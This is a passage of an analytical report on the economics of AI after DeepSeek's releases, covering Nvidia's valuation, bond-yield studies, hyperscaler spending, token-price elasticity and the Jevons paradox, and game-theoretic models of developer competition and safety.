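On average, analysts did not lower their forecasts of Nvidia's sales, which they might have done if investors were selling because they expected fewer chip orders. Vlastelica and Reinicke (2025), in *Nvidia's shaken aura of invincibility is set for an earnings test*, reported on 26 February that the consensus forecast of Nvidia's 2026 earnings had stayed steady over the past quarter, while the revenue forecast had risen by about 2%. That quarter began well before the sell-off, so earlier increases could hide a small cut in February, but hardly one of 17%.

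A share's price equals expected earnings per share times the multiple, which is the price investors will pay for each dollar of those earnings. Expected earnings did not change, so the whole fall must have come from a lower multiple. By late February, Nvidia traded at 28 times expected earnings, below its ten-year average and close to the Nasdaq 100 index's multiple of 26.

A lower multiple could mean that investors saw more risk or had become more pessimistic in general. On 12 February, BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia Shares No Longer Bulletproof as DeepSeek Fears Linger* (2025) quoted analysts as saying that "the cynicism is overwhelming". Vlastelica and Reinicke wrote that hedge funds had been selling technology shares and that investors were slower to buy after this fall than after earlier ones.

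But a lower multiple can also reflect lower expected sales in years that the consensus doesn't cover. In the earlier example, a share fell from $100 to $83 although forecasts for the next two years had not changed. S&P Global's *Blackwell progress key to upcoming NVIDIA earnings* (2025) shows how much analysts disagreed about later years. The most pessimistic analyst expected Nvidia's revenue to start falling in fiscal 2027, the year ending in January 2027, and the most optimistic expected it to triple from its fiscal 2025 level.

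Analysts also disagreed about the quarter that had just ended, with estimates for sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, ranging from $6 billion to $19 billion. Morningstar's *Nvidia Earnings* gives the actual figure as $11 billion and reports that Nvidia expected total revenue of $43 billion in the next quarter, slightly above the consensus of $42.1 billion. Morningstar saw no meaningful sign of weaker demand, but limited that judgment to "the near-term".

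The analysts' steady outlook is weak evidence of what the investors who sold believed. In the days after the sell-off, the analysts' average price target was $175 while the shares traded at $116, according to *Nvidia ETF Tops Inflows in Wake of Big Drop in Stock Price*. An investor who shared that view would have expected a gain of about 50% within a year and had little reason to sell.

### Interest rates and transformative AI

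Bonds offer a different view of investors' beliefs, because a government bond's payments don't depend on who makes chips or sells models. In a standard economic model, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is roughly

r = ρ + γg + p.

Here *ρ* measures people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they become richer, and *p* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe after which nobody would need savings. Greater uncertainty about future consumption makes people save more, which lowers the rate. If *γ* is 2 and people come to expect growth of 5% a year instead of 2%, the real rate rises by 6 percentage points, because people who expect to be richer later want to spend more now and will save only for a higher return.

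*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) points out that AI could raise rates through either term. AI that serves people well would raise *g*, and AI that might destroy humanity would raise *p*. Yet real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low when the three first made the argument in an online post. They concluded that either such AI was unlikely to arrive within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

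The level of interest rates is an imperfect measure of investors' beliefs about AI because government borrowing, inflation and central banks affect it too. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) instead measures how bond yields changed around AI releases. Its July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

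Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the falls. In one test they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each calendar year as the real releases, and counted how often these produced equally large changes. In another they kept the release dates and shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days. They also split the releases by whether users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their median date for the arrival of general AI earlier (17 releases) or later (13 releases) around the time of the release.

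The table gives the probability of changes at least as large if the releases had no effect, adjusted for the many bonds they tested.

| Releases | Trading days before and after | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| All | 30 | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| Forecast moved earlier | 15 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Forecast moved earlier | 30 | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| Forecast moved later | 15 | 97.6% | 100% |
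| Forecast moved later | 30 | 74.4% | 100% |

The evidence is strongest for the releases that brought forecasts forward, and it weakens in the longer window. The shifted-yield test also covers fewer releases, because it needs 199 trading days of later data.

Yields moved in the opposite direction from the one Chow and colleagues' theory would predict if faster AI progress means faster growth. Taken literally, the model implies that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year with a *γ* of 2, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the growth effect would add up to about 1.5 points a year, which Andrews and Farboodi themselves consider surprisingly large. Economists have proposed several ways in which good news about AI could lower yields:

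- Owners of shares gain while workers who hold bonds expect to earn less, so those workers save more.
- Wealthy households receive most of the gains and save a large part of them.
- Faster growth strengthens the government's finances and makes its bonds safer, as Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with Hanno Lustig, suggest. But Andrews and Farboodi found no matching change in the cost of insuring US government debt.

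Economic theory doesn't settle which way yields should move. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), expecting transformative AI raises interest rates substantially. Maresca later built a model in which the risk-free rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new kinds of goods, for example, people may save to buy them later.

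*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) raises a more basic problem with the evidence. Across 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight, long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the average effect was close to zero. Open and closed models use similar technology, so it is hard to attribute these movements to beliefs about AI progress alone. Companies may borrow more to build their own systems when they can download a model, or the release dates may coincide with other news. Andrews and Farboodi report that their results are similar when they add Meta and DeepSeek, but Björkegren's sample also includes open models from Alibaba, Mistral, Google and OpenAI.

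### Had investors already priced in algorithmic progress?

The bond studies do not answer this question because they concern growth and catastrophe. An investor can expect AI to transform the economy without having any view on how much compute it will take. Andrews and Farboodi also found no clear response in Nvidia's share price to the releases.

The drop in Nvidia's share price on 27 January is a better test. Investors who expect training costs to fall steadily should react only to savings beyond that trend, so the elasticity implied by the drop depends on how much of DeepSeek's saving surprised them.

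| Surprise in efficiency | Elasticity implied by a 17% fall |
|---|---|
| Tenfold | 0.92 |
| Twofold | 0.73 |
| 1.25-fold | 0.17 |

The last row applies to an investor who followed the trend estimated by Ho and colleagues and so expected a model like GPT-4 to cost about $7 million to train by December 2024. DeepSeek's $5.6 million was lower than that by a factor of 1.25. Even if cheaper AI attracted no extra use, compute demand would fall by only 20%. A 17% fall would mean that this investor expected almost no extra use, which is hard to believe of an Nvidia shareholder. Either the investors who set the price that day had not priced in the trend, or they were reacting to something other than training efficiency, such as stronger competition.

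The quiet month after V3's release and the weaker reactions to DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 could equally mean that investors already expected efficiency to improve, were not paying attention, or had better news to think about. Analysts' published revenue forecasts don't show which explanation is right, because they combine the amount of AI work with the compute each task needs. An analyst who expects ten times the work at a tenth of the compute per task would forecast the same chip sales as one who expects neither to change.

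## What happened to AI use, chip sales and data-centre spending

The fall in chip orders that some investors expected when they sold Nvidia shares on 27 January 2025 did not happen in at least the next seven quarters. The hyperscalers raised their budgets, and Nvidia's sales grew faster in 2026 than in 2025. It is much harder to tell how much of that growth happened because AI became cheaper.

### What the hyperscalers spent

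Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon all reported results within two weeks of the sell-off, and none cut its spending plans. Alphabet announced capital expenditure of $75 billion for 2025, over 40% more than the year before, and Amazon indicated about $100 billion. Mark Zuckerberg said it was too early to know what DeepSeek meant for infrastructure spending, but Meta kept its budget. The chief executives of Alphabet and Amazon argued, much as Satya Nadella did, that cheaper AI would make more uses worthwhile.

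All four companies then spent more than they had planned. The table gives capital expenditure in billions of dollars. The 2026 guidance comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and the earlier figures come from the companies' own reports.

| Company | 2024 | Plan in early 2025 | 2025 | Guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | About 100 | 128 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 75 | 91 | 195–205 |
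| Microsoft | 76 | 80 (year to June 2025) | 118 | 170 |
| Meta | 39 | 60–65 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total | About 250 | | About 410 | 720–740 |

In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

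Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly", but none of the four companies has given a figure. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion between them unless the industry slows down.

Not all of this money buys AI computing. Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). When chips or memory become more expensive, a larger budget may buy little extra computing.

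### Nvidia's sales

Nvidia's revenue was $35.1 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2024, according to AlphaStreet's *NVDA Earnings*. DeepSeek released V3 two months later. The next table shows Nvidia's revenue in the quarters that followed, in billions of dollars.

| Quarter ending in | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 39.3 | 68.1 | 73% |
| April | 44 | 82 | 86% |
| July | 46.7 | 96.2 | 106% |
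| October | 57.0 | 115.8 | 103% |

Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of the revenue in Nvidia's latest results, reported on 17 November 2026. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, was 74.8%, up from 73.4% a year earlier. Deutsche Bank's January 2025 warning about chipmakers' profit margins had therefore not come true for Nvidia.

Revenue understates the growth in computing power, because each dollar buys more of it every year. Nvidia's revenue rose 3.3-fold between late 2024 and late 2026. If hardware performance per dollar kept rising at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, a dollar bought 2.2 times as much computing by the end of that period, so the computing capacity Nvidia sold each quarter rose roughly sevenfold.

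Nvidia's own forecasts show slower growth but no decline. In August it predicted that revenue would rise 70% in its next fiscal year, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026). Blackwood's *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (2026) reports that the company forecasts close to $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027. That would be 12% more than in the previous quarter, when revenue rose 20%. Gloomier estimates, such as UBS's warning about pauses in data-centre construction, came from outside the company.

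### Token volumes on OpenRouter

Customers also used far more AI. Taboga tracks how many trillions of tokens pass each week through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards developers' requests to many models.

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 |

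Total token use rose 109-fold in 18 months. The four American developers' share fell from 64% to 23%, but use of their models still rose 39-fold.

OpenRouter is a small part of the market. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 300 trillion a week. That is roughly 40 times what OpenRouter processed three months later. OpenRouter's data excludes ChatGPT subscription use and anything companies buy directly from a developer or a hyperscaler. A company that moves its existing requests to OpenRouter adds to the count without using any more AI. OpenRouter also makes it easy to switch models, so it probably attracts customers who care more than most about price.

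Token counts are also a poor measure of compute, because a small model uses much less arithmetic per token. Taboga cites average 2025 prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. If we apply those prices to both dates and count everything outside the four American developers as open, the value of a week's tokens rises 51-fold, from about $0.7 million to $35 million. That is half the growth in the token count, because so much of the new use went to cheap models.

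Amazon's Bedrock service gives companies access to models from many developers. It handled nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier, while Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on it, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, an account of Amazon's October call with analysts. If both figures applied to the same customers, the average price of a token would have fallen by 59%. Lower prices alone could explain a 17-fold rise in use only if the elasticity of demand were about 3.2. That is implausibly high, like the figure for Scottish iron, and the most likely explanation is again that demand was growing for other reasons.

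### Memory after TurboQuant

In March 2026, investors sold memory shares because they feared that Google's compression method would reduce demand for memory. But in August, Nvidia warned about shortages of memory components, Global News reported. In October, Intel blamed high memory prices for much of the slump it expected in personal computers, according to Morningstar.

The shortage does not prove that compression raised demand for memory. In the earlier example, sixfold compression of the cache in AI servers lowered total demand for memory by about 8%. If AI companies buy half of all memory and their needs grow by 50% in a year for other reasons, total demand rises by 25%, about three times as much as compression removes. Memory would then become scarce with or without compression, but the shortage would be worse without it.

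Compression may also have let server owners take on customers they would otherwise have turned away. But measuring either effect would require data on how widely companies adopted TurboQuant and what they did with the memory it saved.

### Why rising spending does not reveal the elasticity

Suppose the price of AI falls 13-fold in a year, as in Roodman and Bye's estimate, and customers' spending doubles. They must be buying 26 times as much. If the lower price caused all of that increase, the elasticity is

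ln 26 / ln 13 ≈ 1.27,

which is high enough for the Jevons paradox. More generally, if the price falls by a factor *P* and spending rises by a factor *S*, this method gives

ε = 1 + ln S / ln P.

The result is above 1 whenever spending rises, so a researcher who uses this method on a growing industry will always find the paradox.

Suppose use would have grown by a factor *G* even at the old price. The lower price then explains only the remaining growth, and the elasticity is 1 + ln(*S*/*G*) / ln *P*.

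| Growth in use from other causes | Growth caused by the lower price | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| None | × 26 | 1.27 |
| × 2 | × 13 | 1.00 |
| × 4 | × 6.5 | 0.73 |
| × 10 | × 2.6 | 0.37 |

If use would have doubled for other reasons, there is no paradox. This is plausible, since use on OpenRouter grew 14-fold in the year to January 2026, according to Taboga's figures.

The elasticity estimate depends just as much on which price is used. A doubling of spending implies an elasticity of 2 with Zhu's estimate that quality-adjusted prices halve each year, but 7.6 with his 10% annual fall in the price of an unchanged model. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), a summary of a talk by the economist Andrey Fradkin, adds that the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly flat while the price of a given level of intelligence fell. If that average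 is used, the formula divides by a price change close to zero.

Better models are one of the other causes. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes a 2026 study in which the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. The study concludes that companies use lower prices to buy better AI. Upgrading for that reason is a response to price, and it could raise compute use if the better model is larger. But a company that starts using AI because a new model can do a job earlier ones couldn't is not responding to price, even if tokens became cheaper at the same time.

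Agents are harder to classify. An agent that reads a whole code library before changing one line may use a thousand times as many tokens as a chatbot answering a question. Customers adopted agents largely because the models had become reliable enough. But a task that takes two million tokens costs $2 at $1 per million and $60 at $30 per million, and fewer people would run it at $60. Some of the growth in tokens per task is therefore a response to price, but token counts alone don't show how much.

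Capital expenditure is an even poorer measure of how customers respond to lower prices, because companies order equipment well before anyone uses it. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun, which extend past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Contracts it has already signed will determine part of its spending in 2027 and 2028, whatever happens to token prices.

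Shortages also make it hard to estimate elasticity from usage. If customers want more computing than Microsoft can supply, their usage depends on how fast Microsoft installs servers. It would grow at the same pace whether their elasticity was 0.8 or 1.5, and only the length of the queue or the price of computing would differ.

### Direct estimates of the elasticity

A better method is to measure how use of a model changes when its price changes but the model itself does not. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an early study of OpenRouter data, explains why researchers need such price changes. It also warns that users may respond differently to a temporary price cut than to a lasting one.

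Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They estimated short-run elasticities "just above one" and concluded that there was "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects". Any elasticity above 1 meets the condition for the paradox, which is that greater efficiency raises total compute use, but at 1.1 a tenfold gain in efficiency raises it by only 26%. They describe the estimates as preliminary.

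An estimate for one model can also overstate how much the whole market responds to a price cut. Suppose a seller cuts its price by 10% and token use on its model rises by 11%, but eight of those 11 percentage points come from people who switched from a competitor. If every seller cut its price by 10%, nobody would gain by switching, and total use would rise by only about 3%. The elasticity is then 1.1 for the single model and about 0.3 for the market, and chip demand depends on the market figure.

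Switching to a cheaper model can reduce a company's spending on AI. Taboga cites reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Lindy was very sensitive to price, but its switch created no new demand for chips.

Lisk (2026), in a study from New York University, estimated a demand model with OpenRouter data. The model includes the option of buying nothing, so Lisk had to assume the size of the potential market. Reducing the multiplier that sets this size from 2.0 to 1.5 raised the average elasticity from about 0.78 to 1.10. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut compute use by 40% at an elasticity of 0.78 and raise it by 26% at 1.10. Whether greater efficiency increases total compute use, the Jevons question, therefore depends on an assumption that cannot be checked against the data. Lisk is more confident that customers are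 more likely to switch between two open models or two closed models than from one group to the other, a result that hardly changed with the assumption.

Comparing different models at their current prices gives a far lower figure. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But better models usually cost more, so the comparison mixes the effect of price with that of quality and hides much of customers' sensitivity to price. In the study's data, Claude Sonnet 4 cost 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash and was used slightly more, while a small Qwen model was cheaper than both and had very few users.

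The blogger whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, also ran regressions on OpenRouter data and found a price elasticity of almost exactly 1. Price explained only 18% of the variation in a given model's token volume.

| Source | Comparison | Elasticity | Compute use after a tenfold efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Between models at different prices | 0.05–0.07 | × 0.11–0.12 |
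| Lisk | Demand model with an assumed market size | 0.78–1.10 | × 0.60–1.26 |
| whoisnnamdi | Regressions on token volumes | About 1 | About × 1 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Short-run response, OpenRouter and Azure | Just above 1 | Slightly above × 1 |

The last column assumes that the elasticity also applies to the whole market and that sellers pass on the full saving. All four sources except *State of AI* report a value near 1, but this agreement is weaker support than it would be if each source covered a separate market, because all four rely on OpenRouter. The long-run elasticity could also be higher.

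*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2026 version of the study by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only OpenRouter data and reports that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. With a fall that large, small differences in the price elasticity of demand have a large effect on compute use. If efficiency caused the whole fall, compute use would double at an elasticity of 1.1 and halve at 0.9.

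The link between training cost and token price is weaker than these calculations assume. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that a model's token price varies with its training cost at an elasticity of 0.432, so tokens from a model that cost a tenth as much to train sell for about 37% of the price. Even that may overstate the effect of training costs, because models that are cheap to train are often small and cheap to run. The study also finds a break in May 2024, after which competition drove prices down more than technology did. Price cuts that only reduce sellers' margins do not reduce the compute each token needs.

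### Taboga's claim about the Jevons paradox

Taboga cites the rise in Nvidia's quarterly revenue from $44 billion to $82 billion between April 2025 and April 2026 and writes, "This is Jevons paradox in practice". He is right that demand for accelerators did not fall. But the rise is an example of the paradox only if greater efficiency caused it, and in the same passage he gives another cause, the shift to reasoning models and agents that use more tokens for each task.

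The measured elasticities allow a rough comparison of predicted and actual growth in spending on compute. In the formula from the discussion of coal, this spending grows with (*A*/*w*)^(*ε* − 1), where *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *w* is the price of compute and *ε* is the elasticity. If algorithms improve threefold a year and *A*/*w* rises about 4.5-fold, as in the earlier estimate for OpenAI, an elasticity of 1.1 implies that spending rises by 16% a year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 110% in the year to October 2026.

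At the threefold rate, efficiency could explain the whole increase in spending only if the elasticity were about 1.5. That rate is an estimate for training, and inference may have improved faster. With Roodman and Bye's 13-fold annual fall in customers' costs, an elasticity of 1.1 would account for a 29% rise in spending, and an elasticity of 1.3 would account for the whole increase. Long-run elasticities of 1.3 or 1.5 are possible, but nobody has measured the long-run elasticity for AI.

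The evidence so far suggests that most of the growth in chip sales probably had causes other than efficiency, including better models, agents and investors' willingness to pay for capacity in advance. Efficiency may have added to that growth or held it back a little. This matters most to a chip company's shareholders if the other causes weaken, because with an elasticity close to 1, cheaper AI would not be enough to keep chip sales growing near their recent rate.

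### Has spending outrun paying demand?

Cloud computing sales are growing quickly, but spending on data centres is growing faster. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39% on a year earlier. Its capital expenditure doubled to $51.1 billion, more than its sales. Meta's revenue rose 26% while its capital expenditure nearly doubled (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

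As a result, the companies are running short of spare cash. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' total free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) at $62 billion for the year to September 2026, down 70% from the year before. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, even though its operations brought in 29% more cash, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow. It sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

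A company pays for a server at once and earns money from it for years, so negative cash flow does not by itself show that demand is too low. Alphabet spends about 65% of its infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. If the four companies divide $730 billion in the same way and their buildings last 20 years on average, their 2026 purchases will lose about $92 billion in value each year. Revenue from customers has to cover that loss, electricity and the cost of capital, as well as the same costs for whatever the companies buy in 2027.

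OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in the autumn of 2026, and Anthropic's was about $46 billion at its second-quarter rate. These figures give a sense of how much more customers would have to pay if spending reaches $1 trillion. The two developers' revenue doesn't have to cover all of that spending, because the hyperscalers also earn money from AI through advertising, office software and thousands of other cloud customers.

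Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has $578 billion of unfulfilled signed orders, and Jassy expects its sales to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. The orders are stronger evidence of demand than a forecast, but AI developers have long paid for part of their computing with investors' money, so their ability to honour these contracts depends on continued funding.

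Some customers are also watching their bills more closely. Citadel Securities' *Global Macro Strategy Tokenomics* (2026) suggests that a recent fall in an index of token spending may partly reflect customers moving from frontier models to cheaper "everyday" ones. If they send the same requests to models that need less compute, demand for chips will fall.

Meta is relying on efficiency to make its investment pay. It told investors in October that its Muse AI takes a lot of compute to run, and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That would make Muse profitable once its sources of revenue are large enough. If people use Muse ten times as much by then, Meta will need about the same computing capacity for it as now. If they use it only three times as much, Meta will need other uses for about 70% of that capacity.

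## Effects on competition between companies and between states

A developer's spending also depends on what its rivals do, and news of a cheap, capable model can raise or lower that spending. Worried investors may charge more to finance chip purchases, which slows the race to build better models. But if a leading developer learns that a rival has caught up, it has a reason to spend more and release its models sooner.

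### When a sell-off slows the race

When a company's share price falls, it must sell more shares to raise the same amount, so its existing owners give up more of the business. Raising $10 billion takes 100 million shares at $100 each, but about 120 million at $83. Lenders may also ask for higher interest.

The January 2025 sell-off mattered little to the hyperscalers, which paid for most of their chips with their own cash. OpenAI relied on investors, and shares in its partner SoftBank fell another 4.7% the next day, according to The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*. Yet within days OpenAI was reportedly preparing one of the largest financing rounds in history, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman*. By late 2026 even Alphabet was selling shares and notes, so a sell-off of the same size could slow construction more.

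News that alarms an incumbent's investors can help a newcomer raise money on better terms. In the days after Kimi K3's release, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, which was 100 times its annual recurring revenue according to the figures Taboga cites.

### A contest for one prize

Economists often model a race like this as a contest. Suppose two developers compete for a prize *P*, the profit from leading the market. They spend *x* and *y* on compute, and the first gets *a* times as much effective compute for each dollar. If its chance of winning equals its share of total effective compute, its expected profit is

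P × ax/(ax + y) − x.

It keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when P × ay/(ax + y)² = 1. The same reasoning for its rival gives P × ax/(ax + y)² = 1. Both conditions hold only if *x* and *y* are equal, and then

x = y = aP/(1 + a)².

With *n* equally efficient developers, total spending is P(n − 1)/n.

| Contest | Each spends | Total spending | Expected profit |
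|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, one four times as efficient | 0.16P | 0.32P | 0.64P for the leader, 0.04P for its rival |
| Two equal developers | 0.25P | 0.50P | 0.25P each |
| Five equal developers | 0.16P | 0.80P | 0.04P each |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. The model assumes that the winner takes the whole prize and that the developers choose their budgets once, at the same time. It also assumes that they know each other's efficiency, can raise any sum, and can buy compute at a fixed price.

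When the weaker developer catches up, both developers raise their spending by 56%, but the former leader's expected profit falls by 61%. Chipmakers can therefore gain while the leading developer's shareholders lose. If every developer adopts the new method, *a* stays the same and so does spending, however large the saving.

The prize may also shrink, because a free model limits what the winner can charge. If it shrinks by more than 36%, two equal developers spend less than the unequal pair did before. Higher financing costs would also reduce demand for compute. If they bring the cost of each dollar of compute to $1.20 for both developers, the two buy 17% less.

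### Who reaches new capabilities first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that when training gets cheaper for everyone, more developers can reach an existing level of performance and the biggest spenders can reach a higher one. If all developers have the same methods, the biggest spender reaches each new capability first and the others follow as costs fall.

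How long a developer takes to match the leader depends on how much smaller its budget is and how fast training costs fall. If algorithmic efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year and hardware performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, the cost of training a given model falls about 4.2-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches each capability about 1.6 years after the leader, and one with a thousandth of it about 4.8 years after.

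DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. If budgets alone explained the delay, DeepSeek's budget would have been about 60% of OpenAI's, which is hard to believe. DeepSeek may have had better methods or learned from other companies' models, and reinforcement learning for reasoning was still cheap because it was new.

Pilz and colleagues describe several conditions that change the result. Where performance has a ceiling, smaller developers catch up. For example, software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and further progress was worth little. But in trading or litigation, a small advantage over an opponent can be worth a lot, so the leader has reason to keep spending. Leaders can also lock in customers before others catch up. A developer that publishes its model's parameters lets others avoid the cost of training that model.

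### Competition and safety

Developers can also try to win by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (the team doesn't care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

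Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *δ* raises its chance of winning by *δ*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk *δ* of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that value exceeds 1. The table applies the formulas to a *μ* of 2 and gives the probability of disaster.

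| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% |

A low-cost training method could increase the danger by letting more teams enter and by showing them how close their rivals are. But more teams can also make the race safer if each knows only its own capability, because weak teams take the most risk and are less likely to win against many others. With a *μ* of 6 and an enmity of 0.5, moving from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

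The model fits a race with one decisive winner much better than it fits the market after R1 and K3, in which several developers kept selling similar AI systems. It also leaves out money, so it cannot show whether a sell-off makes developers more careful or more likely to cut safety budgets first.

### What developers did after R1 and K3

On the day of the sell-off, Sam Altman called R1 impressive, promised "much better models" and wrote "we will pull up some releases", according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*. He added that more compute was "more important now than ever before". The contest model predicts that a leader will react this way when a rival catches up, though Altman also had investors to reassure.

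OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January. Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks, so R1 could at most have changed the details of the launch. Mercer and colleagues nevertheless describe o3-mini as a response to DeepSeek. On 2 February OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that writes research reports. Mercer and colleagues thought it too early to tell whether OpenAI had rushed it.

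OpenAI reportedly cut its prices twice within days. Competition from R1 is a plausible reason, since o1-preview cost 27 times as much, but OpenAI had been lowering its prices long before DeepSeek became famous.

Altman's remarks on open-weight models are more direct evidence of DeepSeek's influence. He acknowledged that OpenAI would have "less of a lead" than in earlier years, according to Slashdot. In the same online Q&A, he said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing model weights. He added in the same answer that some colleagues disagreed and that the issue was "not our current highest priority" (Willison, 2025).

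OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS models in August 2025. Taboga counts them as part of the American response to DeepSeek, together with Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron models. But Google launched Gemma in February 2024, almost a year before DeepSeek released R1. Industry insiders also told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI changed its policy because business customers wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and because keeping everything closed became harder to justify as competitors caught up. DeepSeek was only one of those competitors.

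The main response to K3 that Taboga describes is a series of new model releases. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash. Neither company could have developed a model that quickly, so K3 could have affected only the release dates.

Some commentators suspect that American developers hold finished models in reserve until a competitor advances. Taboga found no public evidence of this. Anthropic did have an unreleased model at the time, called Model 2 in its August 2026 risk report, which covers events up to 15 July, the day before K3's release. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can replace Anthropic's own researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He suggests that Anthropic may have kept it back because it was specialised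 or dangerous, or because releasing it would help competitors.

Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days because it didn't have enough compute to serve everyone who wanted K3. Some American companies were already using its models. DoorDash's technology chief told Gordon that the company was moving "lower-level work" to Kimi for better quality at a lower cost, and the coding company Cursor had built an agent on an earlier Kimi model. Customers like these put pressure on American developers' prices even when they keep using the best closed models for harder work.

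### Secrecy about efficiency

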